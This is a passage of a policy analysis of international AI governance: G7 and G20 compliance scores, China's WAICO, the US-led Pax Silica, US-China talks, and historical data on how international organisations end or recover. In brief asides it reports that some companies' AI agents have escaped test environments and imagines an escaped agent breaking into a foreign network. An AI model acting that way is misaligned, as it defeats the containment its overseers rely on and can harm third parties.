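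Counting completed assessments would also overstate UNESCO's achievements if governments ignored the findings. A ministry can welcome a list of gaps in its data protection law without amending the law. Governments also volunteer for assessments, and those already planning an AI strategy have the most to gain from free expert help. The best evidence of influence would be a law or budget that filled a gap soon after UNESCO's experts identified it, especially if the government had not already planned it.

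### Trends since 2023

None of these measures yet provides a reliable trend for AI. The G20 series has one AI score from 2023 and none afterwards. The OECD index has one edition, the analysis of the Hiroshima reports covers one round, and the Seoul commitments date only from 2024. The number of published safety frameworks has grown since September 2023, but it started from almost nothing and measures what companies do more than what governments do.

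The G7 comes closest to having a usable series of compliance scores. Its members' compliance with commitments on digital technology and AI was 97% for those made in 2023 and 94% for those made in 2024, according to *G7 France*. For the six made in 2025, it was 83% that December. That score is interim, and interim scores often rise. The G20's average for its Rio commitments, for example, rose from 64% to 70%. The G7 scores are consistent with a small decline or none.

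Across all subjects, the G20's average score fell from 85% for New Delhi to 70% for Rio, and the American score fell from 94% to 27%, the lowest of any member. The Rio assessment covers November 2024 to August 2025, mostly under President Trump. Because the G20 has 21 members, the American drop accounts for only about three of the fifteen points lost. The analysts also chose different commitments for the two assessments, so some of the decline may be because the Rio commitments were harder to meet. The United States received partial marks, better than its average, on the only digital commitment assessed for Rio, which concerned the transparency of online platforms.

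The Toronto group usually publishes its final report shortly before the next summit, so its results for Johannesburg should appear around the Miami summit in December 2026. If the analysts chose to assess one of the Johannesburg declaration's AI commitments, the report will include the first G20 score for AI from a period in which the United States boycotted one summit and then hosted the next.

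## The rival groupings and who belongs to them

In 2025 and 2026, while members of the older forums argued over wording and dues, China and the United States each began recruiting countries into its own group. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. Commentators often describe the two as rival blocs.

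Each group has a clear leading power, but either may not have the exclusive rules or benefits that would make it a bloc. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks in the summer of 2026.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and invited developing countries to help write the rules, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That autumn, President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. The United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting, according to Brookings.

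No country formally announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, twelve other Asian countries, ten African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members.

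WAICO has a firmer formal basis than the G20 or the AI summits because it rests on a treaty and has a permanent headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. The ministry's summary mentions no power to impose rules on members or penalise them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI.

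Voluntary standards can matter a great deal, because a ministry that buys equipment built to one country's specifications usually has to make its next purchase fit the first. But China did not need a new organisation to influence standards. In *Token diplomacy*, an article for the news site Semafor, Capelouto (2026) recalls that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition, which many developing countries adopted. China also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, and every major car-making power backed them.

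Less is known about WAICO's funding. The foreign ministry's summary contains nothing about membership fees or voting. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, reported in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. The benefits announced alongside WAICO are gifts from China. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa. About 1,000 places a year is useful but small for the whole developing world. If China keeps paying for most of the programme, other members will get services cheaply but have little leverage over what the organisation does.

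The agreement also needs national ratification. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first member to ratify. Neither announcement gives the number of ratifications needed to bring the agreement into force. The 38 signatures show diplomatic interest, but a government that has signed can still decide not to ratify.

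### How China explains its aims, and how critics see them

Chinese officials say they want to share AI's benefits with countries that the leading companies have neglected. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country". Guo said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, and invited more countries to join. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University study that closely follows official policy, argues that export controls and technology alliances leave smaller countries with fewer choices and higher costs. It presents China's open models and training as public goods, and the UN as the main channel for governing AI.

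A month before the signing, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join the organisation. Washington was never likely to accept, and Beijing surely knew that. The Washington Examiner objected that China had put "World" in the name of an organisation that left out the United States, but the US absence was also an American choice.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society, 2026) sets out two more serious readings. The first is that China is building a parallel institution so that it can set standards and make countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. The second is that WAICO complements the UN, because its training programmes and its offer of data and computing power closely match the Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed. Graylin, who wrote this part, thinks the first reading is right about China's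 intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do.

The first reading is weaker than the claim about dependence, because the UN's AI bodies cannot make binding rules and China therefore has little to pre-empt there. Whether WAICO creates dependence will depend on what its members buy and install. The technology analyst Kyle Chan doubts that they will get much, and Capelouto quotes him as saying that China's AI diplomacy efforts "don't have much substance".

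It is also unclear what "safe" would mean in a WAICO standard. Graylin reports that Chinese regulators still understand AI safety mainly as control over information, including keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's answers. Critics fear that standards written in Shanghai could make such control look normal elsewhere. A shared test for chatbots might have this effect, though a training course on farm forecasting is unlikely to.

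### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. Early signatories included Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Ten more joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Brookings puts the total at 24. Taiwan, which many governments do not recognise as a state, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

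Members bring different things to the supply chain. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea produces memory chips, Kazakhstan mines critical minerals and Panama controls a shipping route. Washington appears to have chosen partners for what they can supply, move or finance, which explains why the list looks odd as a club of like-minded democracies.

The group has some money but no common budget. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for grants from a Pax Fund, which repurposes money that Congress set aside for international work under the 2022 CHIPS Act. The department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million. The first project is a digital system to prove where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and to speed their shipment through ports. Panama will test it, and other Pax Silica members could follow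 if the trial succeeds.

Pax Silica is therefore less of an institution than WAICO, but it comes closer to offering a benefit that only members receive. If a factory's goods clear customs faster because its government belongs to the group, the factory's owners have a commercial reason to want that government to stay. By contrast, people can download Chinese open models whether or not their government has joined WAICO.

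At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which supports a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica has fewer members, which suggests that the United States can find partners more easily for a favourable statement about AI than for a supply-chain arrangement.

### The export programme and "trusted partners"

The United States also builds ties through sales. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which told the Commerce Department to set up an export programme. Groups of companies propose a complete package for a particular country or region, including chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees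 and diplomacy. A country that buys a whole package joins no grouping, but it would find it expensive to replace one part with a Chinese product.

A month before the Shanghai signing, G7 leaders meeting at Évian in France discussed a more selective arrangement. TNW's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that they considered giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. France had invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called at the summit for an American-led coalition to set international rules, and Canada agreed. Neither TNW nor Brookings reports an agreed list of partners or criteria for choosing them.

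The idea was topical because, the week before the summit, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to shut down two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order cut off every foreign user. Capelouto describes massive disruption for companies and governments abroad. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued that the order had damaged Washington's hopes of exporting American AI. A complete American AI system is harder to sell to foreign governments once they have seen that Washington can switch part of it off.

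American officials say their approach is to share technology with allies they can trust while protecting it from theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that "Open source is not open season on American IP", referring to Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that China promises partnership but leaves those who accept its offers dependent on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard Chinese technical standards".

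The American and Chinese governments criticize each other largely for creating dependence, and both have a point. An American company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, and Washington can order it to do so. A downloaded Chinese model keeps working if relations worsen, although its user may lose access to updates and newer versions. This advantage may shrink, since Graylin and colleagues cite reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its most advanced models.

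### What members gain and give up

For a poor country, signing the WAICO agreement costs little for now, puts it in line for training and technical help, and may give it some influence. Belarus' communications minister said that membership "opens up wide opportunities for participation in shaping the international agenda", according to SB News' *Development under control*, an article in a Belarusian newspaper that openly takes China's side. Few other AI forums give Belarus much of a role, and GPAI would be unlikely to admit it.

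Brazil has less need of a platform because it already belongs to the G20 and GPAI. France also invited it to Évian as a partner country a month before it signed in Shanghai. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) links Brazil's membership to its growing cooperation with China on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. Forum Macao promotes China's ties with Portuguese-speaking countries, so it has reason to stress this link, but the commercial motive is plausible.

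Pax Silica's members can hope for investment, faster shipping and a better chance of buying scarce American chips. Their declaration is not legally binding, but they may come under pressure to keep Chinese suppliers out of projects that the group supports, and China could retaliate in trade. The stakes are highest for small mineral exporters, which benefit if both sides court them but would suffer if either asked them to choose.

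So far neither group seems to have asked countries to choose between them. Kazakhstan sent its deputy prime minister, who is also its minister for AI, to sign in Shanghai three weeks after the country joined Pax Silica. Neither group's published terms forbid membership of the other, whereas belonging to both would be awkward or impossible if they were military alliances or customs unions.

### How far the memberships overlap

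A simple calculation gives a more general test. Divide the number of members that two groups share by the number that belong to at least one of them:

overlap = shared members ÷ (members of A + members of B − shared members)

The result is 0% if two groups share no members and 100% if their lists are identical. The table gives the results for WAICO (38 members), Pax Silica (24, including the United States) and GPAI (47). The European Union counts as one member in each group it has joined.

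| Groups | Shared members | Members of either | Overlap | States in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO and Pax Silica | 1 | 61 | 2% | Kazakhstan |
| WAICO and GPAI | 2 | 83 | 2% | Brazil, Serbia |
| Pax Silica and GPAI | 15 | 56 | 27% | Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, United States |

These are minimum figures. The WAICO rows count only the 22 members that governments and news reports name individually. Most of the other 16 are in Africa or Asia. Including them is unlikely to change the result much, because OECD countries make up most of GPAI, and in July Graylin was still waiting to see whether any OECD member would seek even observer status. GPAI's only non-OECD members in Africa and Asia are India, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Singapore. Even if all four had joined WAICO, the overlap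 would be below 8%. The table also omits four early Pax Silica signatories, and including them could raise Pax Silica's overlap with GPAI to 37% at most.

The formula also understates the connection between groups of different sizes. GPAI has almost twice as many members as Pax Silica, so their overlap would be only 51% even if every Pax Silica member belonged to GPAI. The share of Pax Silica's members that also belong to GPAI is more informative, and it is at least 63% (15 of 24). Only three of WAICO's 22 named members belong to either of the other groups.

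Most wealthy democracies have stayed out of WAICO, and few WAICO members belong to GPAI, which the OECD hosts. But GPAI is not an American bloc. It predates Pax Silica by more than five years, its members decide by consensus, and some of them, including France and Canada, did not join Pax Silica in June. The low overlap between WAICO and GPAI also reflects wealth and admission rules. Most of WAICO's African and Central Asian members had never belonged to GPAI, so they did not leave it for WAICO.

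"Bloc" better describes what each power may be trying to build than what exists. To turn WAICO into a bloc, a government would have to reserve something valuable for WAICO's members. Washington could do the same for its partners immediately by making "trusted partner" access conditional on keeping Chinese technology out.

### What membership lists leave out

The agreements a government signs are a poor guide to whose technology it uses. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and GPAI, yet Capelouto names it among the governments that seem relaxed about building on Chinese models. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's technology commission, told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" and that China was "just catching up". Three days after the article appeared, Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement. Chinese companies had built the country's national fibre network with the help of Chinese state loans,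 but Mwasaga is developing a national AI system that local companies can use with either American or Chinese models.

China itself depends on the other side's chips. Graylin found that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading international ones, and that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class hardware, which they access through partners abroad. China, which founded WAICO, would therefore be among the countries most exposed if the United States tightened its controls.

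Most governments have little computing power to bring to either group. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Comparing the groups by membership alone would greatly overstate the Chinese side's hardware and miss how widely its free models have spread.

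A better measure of dependence would record who supplies a country's chips, who owns its data centres, which models its ministries use and how long it would take to replace each. Companies treat much of this information as a commercial secret, but governments could collect it themselves. Those that plan to deal with both powers have the strongest reason to do so.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

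The United States and China have meanwhile begun to talk directly. In May 2026 they said they would work together on AI guardrails, although TNW found few details a month later. After the two presidents met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

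Such a channel could help even without agreement on values. If an AI agent that had escaped from an American company's test system broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Graylin points to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to stop encounters between their navies from escalating, even though they expected to remain adversaries. An AI version would need a shared list of incident types, a standard report form and a threshold for sending one.

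Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

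The unwritten promise is difficult to rely on because each side can later describe it differently, and "human involvement" could mean anything from choosing every target to approving a long machine-generated list. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had at least put on record a narrower commitment that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In July Graylin thought that Chinese officials would give little support to proposals about losing control of advanced AI, and that the two countries had a better chance of cooperating against criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The Chinese wording in Shenzhen may suggest more support than he expected, though a phrase in a summit readout does not prove him wrong. Xi had also talked about safety in Shanghai, in terms that one leading AI safety researcher joked "could have been written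 by me".

People in China repeatedly told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. They also saw nobody on either side with the standing to negotiate for years, as Henry Kissinger once had. Graylin adds that Washington lacks a domestic political coalition that could sustain a technical agreement.

The other members of WAICO and Pax Silica are not part of these talks. If the two powers agree on how to report incidents or test models, other governments may adopt an arrangement that neither group discussed. That would reduce the danger of a split but would not make participation more equal, which China says is WAICO's purpose.

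### Groupings that neither power leads

The most demanding text comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must make sure AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people ways to challenge harmful decisions. They can choose how to deal with private companies, and the treaty exempts national security. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to come into force.

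The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and ratification would need the support of a government that rejects global AI governance. China took no part in the negotiations. Georgia also signed on the first day and has since joined WAICO. The two treaties are compatible, because one sets duties on human rights and the other creates an organisation for cooperation, so signing either is weak evidence of which camp a government belongs to.

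The UN agency ITU has gone further in mixing the two sides. In July 2026 it helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members and aims to help the 2.2 billion people still offline. The leaders of Kazakhstan and Togo, both WAICO members, sit on it with the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. Connecting people to the internet is an easier subject than controlling advanced models, and American companies can expect to gain customers from it.

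French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have AI tested by outsiders "where appropriate", according to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

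The Paris Call has less support and is less precise than the promises on risk thresholds made at the Seoul summit of 2024, which Google, Meta and the United States all backed. Its one practical advantage is that its signatories include companies whose agents have escaped from test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic can now warn France, Canada and the other four governments about the next escape, even though the United States has not signed. Those governments would learn nothing from Google, Meta or any Chinese developer under this arrangement.

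## How other international organisations declined or recovered

International work on AI is too recent to show what usually happens when a forum loses support. Political scientists have tracked hundreds of older organisations, some founded in the nineteenth century, and their data give a rough idea of how often those that lose support end, become inactive or recover.

### How often organisations end

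In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. The study included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed, having lasted 23 years on average.

The 39% overstates how often cooperation stopped. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with other bodies or became part of them, much as GPAI became part of the OECD. Only 110 of the 561, about a fifth, ended because their members dissolved them, let their treaties expire or stopped using them.

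Two other studies distinguish between these outcomes. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) examined a sample of 150 organisations, and *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examined 532. Both count an organisation as dead if it has fewer than three members, has no secretariat or has not held a full meeting for ten years, provided no other body has taken over its work.

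| Study | Organisations | Period | Replaced or merged | Ended outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 | 1815–2015 | 18% | 20% |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 | 1815–2014 | 17% | 24% |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532 | 1909–2014 | Not counted as ended | 26% |

The rates differ partly because the researchers classify some cases differently. In any year, an organisation's chance of ending outright was below 1%.

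Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classed about 52% of a sample of international economic organisations since 1950 as active, 10% as dead and nearly 38% as "zombies", which exist in name but show minimal activity. If AI forums behave similarly, they are more likely to become inactive than to close.

Idle organisations can become active again. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take over its rotating presidency, and resumed in 2012. Under the ten-year rule, researchers would have counted it as dead long before 2012.

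The OECD also grew out of an organisation that had stalled. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, describes how the United States set up its predecessor, the OEEC, in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. When the aid wound down in the 1950s, members kept meeting but could not agree on a European free trade area. In 1961 they turned the organisation into the OECD and gave it new work, such as collecting data and reviewing national policies. Gray argues that the regular meetings let governments renegotiate the organisation's purpose. But the meetings would not have been enough if members had not wanted something new from it.

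### What helps an organisation last

The size of the secretariat is the strongest predictor in Debre and Dijkstra's study. Their statistical model implies that having more than 50 permanent staff cuts an organisation's risk of ending in a given year. Over the whole period studied, the risk falls to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and since 1945 to about a tenth.

Only four large organisations in the sample ended outright. Three, including the League of Nations, did so after major upheavals such as the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which dealt with computing, closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO was competing with it. This is only one case, but it is the closest in the sample to AI, where the technology also changes quickly and several forums do similar work.

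Staff can help an organisation survive by finding compromises between governments, proposing new tasks when the old ones run out and looking for other donors. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to pay more, and it stayed open.

There are two reasons to treat the staffing result with caution. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of their 150 organisations, and most of the organisations with missing numbers had failed. They classed an organisation as small when historical sources gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so poor records may have exaggerated the effect. Governments also give more staff to organisations they value, so hiring 50 people would not save a forum that its members no longer wanted.

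Older organisations are also more likely to survive. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 22% of the 218 organisations that ended did so within ten years of their founding, and about half did so within twenty. The risk falls after about 30 years and levels off at around 50. UNESCO and the OECD are both past that age, while WAICO is just entering its riskiest years.

Organisations with many members, worldwide reach and technical work also tend to last longer. Of 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the First World War or in the decade after it. The survivors had 14 members on average, compared with seven for those that ended. Only two of the 19 technical bodies ended, and ITU, founded in 1865, was among those that survived.

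Sticking to technical subjects such as testing methods would protect AI forums only while governments see those subjects as technical. A European conference on railway standards formally survived the First World War, but it was practically deadlocked after 1914 because armies moved by rail and France and Germany were fighting for control of it. It dissolved in 1938. Governments that see AI as a source of military power may treat shared AI standards the same way.

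Debre and Dijkstra found no clear benefit from treaty clauses that let members leave or amend the rules. They also found that when members' views diverge, as measured by their votes in the UN General Assembly, governments are more likely to replace an organisation but no more likely to close it outright. This suggests that disagreement over AI is more likely to produce new forums than to leave governments without any.

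### When members leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals by governments between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and finds no recent increase. Governments are more likely to leave when their views differ from those of other members or when their power is declining. Many threaten to leave in order to bargain, and about 90% of threats are not carried out. In 2018 President Trump threatened to withdraw the United States from the Universal Postal Union, but the country stayed after obtaining lower costs.

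Withdrawals rarely cause an international organisation to end. In the 2024 study, 13% of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's end, and the average withdrawal had no clear effect on whether the organisation survived.

The two versions also differ on what happens when several members leave. In the draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated that an organisation's risk of dying roughly triples when a third of its members go. The published study leaves out two organisations so small that the withdrawals themselves ended them, and it no longer finds a statistically significant effect. The evidence that a wave of exits kills an organisation is therefore weak.

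Who leaves seems to matter more. When a founding member leaves, the risk that the organisation ends in the following year is about five times as high. This may be partly because founders leave organisations that are already failing, as happened with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance.

Organisations that lost an economically powerful member, by contrast, had a lower estimated risk of ending. Of 51 organisations that lost such a member, only five ended outright. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining members may unite or carry out reforms, and that the powerful state may return. However, the estimate is so extreme that it probably means no organisation in the data ended within a year of losing a powerful member. It is therefore poor evidence that losing one makes an organisation stronger.

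The United States is often both a founder and the most powerful member, so the two findings point in opposite directions. The study reports that none of the 12 organisations the United States left between 1919 and 2011 ended, but it also describes the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which ended in 1990.

The effects of a large member's departure can take years to appear, as they did at the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave, which cost UNIDO a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The 2024 study counts this as a case of members banding together. UNIDO still exists, but Britain left in 2012, and eight other countries, including Denmark, had left by 2017.

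### How often countries return

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the share of departing countries that later rejoin at 40% in their 2024 study and at about half in 2026. The United States rejoined six of the 12 organisations it had left:

| Organisation | Announced exit | Returned | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |
| INTERPOL | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
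| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibition Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |

The median gap between a member giving notice of its exit and returning is 14 years. That may be soon enough for an organisation that deals with coffee or exhibitions, but governments could settle the main rules and technical standards for AI long before then.

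A new government may bring a country back into an international organisation, but it does not guarantee a return and is not always necessary for one. South Africa rejoined several organisations after apartheid ended. The United States left UNESCO under President Ronald Reagan and stayed out throughout Bill Clinton's presidency. George W. Bush, another Republican, then reversed Reagan's decision. The United States also left the International Labour Organization in 1977 under President Jimmy Carter, and rejoined in 1980 while he was still in office. Carter left because he wanted the support of trade unions, business and pro-Israel groups for other policies, according to Good Authority's *Brexit isn't all that special. Here's why nations leave international organizations*.

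### UNESCO without the United States

The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and returned in 2003. It stopped paying dues in 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine, but remained a member until 2018. By the time the United States rejoined in 2023, UNESCO had gone about 12 years without American dues. When the next US withdrawal takes effect in December 2026, the country will have spent about 24 of the previous 42 years outside UNESCO.

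UNESCO could do more about some reasons for leaving than others. In the 1980s the United States complained of mismanagement and uncontrolled spending. UNESCO cut its budget and changed how it hired staff, and when President George W. Bush announced in 2002 that the country would return, he said the organisation "has been reformed". Another reason for returning was that he wanted international support for the "war on terror" and the coming war in Iraq.

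The later dispute over Palestine was much harder to resolve, because UNESCO could not satisfy the United States without reversing its members' decision to admit Palestine. President Joe Biden brought the United States back in 2023 although Palestine was still a member. His administration cited UNESCO's better management and finances, and it did not want to leave China to set global standards. The second return therefore owed more to a change in US policy than to a concession from UNESCO. The complaints behind the latest US withdrawal are also hard to resolve through better management.

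UNESCO responded differently each time it lost American funding. After 1984 it reformed its management, after 2011 its staff led the response to a budget crisis, and after 2018 it found more donors. It also kept producing new texts, including its 2021 AI Recommendation, which it adopted during the second American absence.

A country that rejoins an international organisation may not regain its earlier influence. Cottiero and Haggard argue that American disengagement helped China become more assertive in UNESCO. In February 2025, a Uyghur linguist lost his place on the speakers' list of a UNESCO conference on language technology after criticising China's treatment of Uyghurs, even though the United States had rejoined by then.

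### Three kinds of AI forum

Like the organisations that usually survive, UNESCO and the OECD are old, are based on treaties and employ far more than 50 people. If the United States left the OECD, the organisation would lose about 18% of its main budget, compared with the quarter that UNIDO lost. The OECD could probably continue most of its work, with fewer staff.

But the studies count whole organisations, so UNESCO could close its AI programme and still be counted as a healthy survivor. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also leaves out bodies created by existing organisations, which would exclude the UN's AI panel and Dialogue. She cites an earlier study, covering 1981 to 1992, which found that such bodies ended at a significantly higher rate than organisations founded directly by states. The UN's durability therefore does little to protect its two AI bodies.

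The G20 has no treaty or secretariat, so it does not meet the definition of an international organisation used in any of these studies. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, it had no formal membership to cancel, and it took over the presidency eight days later. A government can return to the G20 far more easily than it can rejoin UNESCO, where it has to apply and may owe old dues.

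The G20 would be in more danger if a country refused to host it. The Arab Maghreb Union lost 18 years that way. The next two G20 hosts are settled, so there is no sign of this yet. A new G20 host can revive a neglected subject within a year, whereas an organisation such as UNESCO often has to wait for its next budget.

The AI summits are harder to judge because they have no permanent members who could leave. Gray's test of meetings and results is more useful for them than death rates. Meetings have continued, though at longer intervals, and the declarations contain fewer specific commitments, which looks like stagnation by Gray's definitions. The voluntary platforms launched in Paris and New Delhi could instead be early signs of change, if governments use them. Gray recommends following such mixed cases over several periods, and four summits are too few for a firm answer.

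If the AI summits ended, it would be because governments stopped offering to host them. Researchers might never record the end, because there would be no treaty to dissolve or headquarters to close. The summits have taken place roughly once a year, so two or three years without an offer to host would be a better warning sign than the ten-year rule.

### Several exits at once

In January 2026 the United States ordered its withdrawal from 66 organisations, more than in any previous order of this kind. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count about 90 formal organisations to which the United States belongs, and only a handful of them are on the list. Most of the other entries are informal groups, funds or parts of the UN.

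Not all international organisations survived earlier waves of withdrawals. The League of Nations had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in 1946. The International Labour Organization lost 12 members in the years around the two world wars but survived. Between 1949 and 1952, the Soviet Union and its neighbours left several global organisations, including UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and formed their own regional ones, but the global organisations survived.

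These cases differ from the present one because the United States, the largest contributor to the UN system, is now cutting its support for many organisations at once. When UNIDO lost its American funding in the 1990s, Denmark and Switzerland had only one gap to help fill. Governments that want to replace American funding today must choose among many causes, so AI programmes have to compete with refugees, health and climate research. The studies examine each withdrawal separately, so they cannot show how well organisations recover when many need new donors at the same time.

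Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas caution that past patterns of withdrawal could change as domestic politics become more polarised. The law professor Jean Galbraith argues in *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that a later US president could rejoin every body on the list that still exists, but would also have to convince other governments that the United States would stay.

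## Theories and forecasts of how long the division will last

The division over AI is likely to last as long as its cause does. Past withdrawals show how often countries return to an organisation, but they do not explain why governments are divided over AI. Analysts offer four main explanations. Leading powers may gain more from controlling chips and models than from common rules. The governments now in office may be responsible, in which case their successors could reverse course. Governments may cooperate only after a serious crisis. A patchwork of forums may also be normal, and even more resilient than one central body.

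### The advantages of control

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that the division follows from how AI is made and who profits from it. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to accept international limits. China will not accept checks that let outsiders examine confidential models and training methods. Both countries hope to be first to build AI that gives them an advantage no rival could match. Smaller countries depend on one or the other for technology and tend to put access before rules.

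If this is right, the division will outlast any president or party, and governments will agree only on texts that restrict nobody. The declarations from New Delhi and Chapel Hill fit that prediction, as does an older pattern. Cihon, Maas and Kemp note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that states with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare.

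But the value of control can change. Kerry and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that successful open models, such as China's DeepSeek R1, could reshape AI governance. A leading power has less to withhold when anyone can download a good model for free, although it can still withhold chips. Deep rivals can also reach some agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up an emergency hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 governments agreed on nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked.

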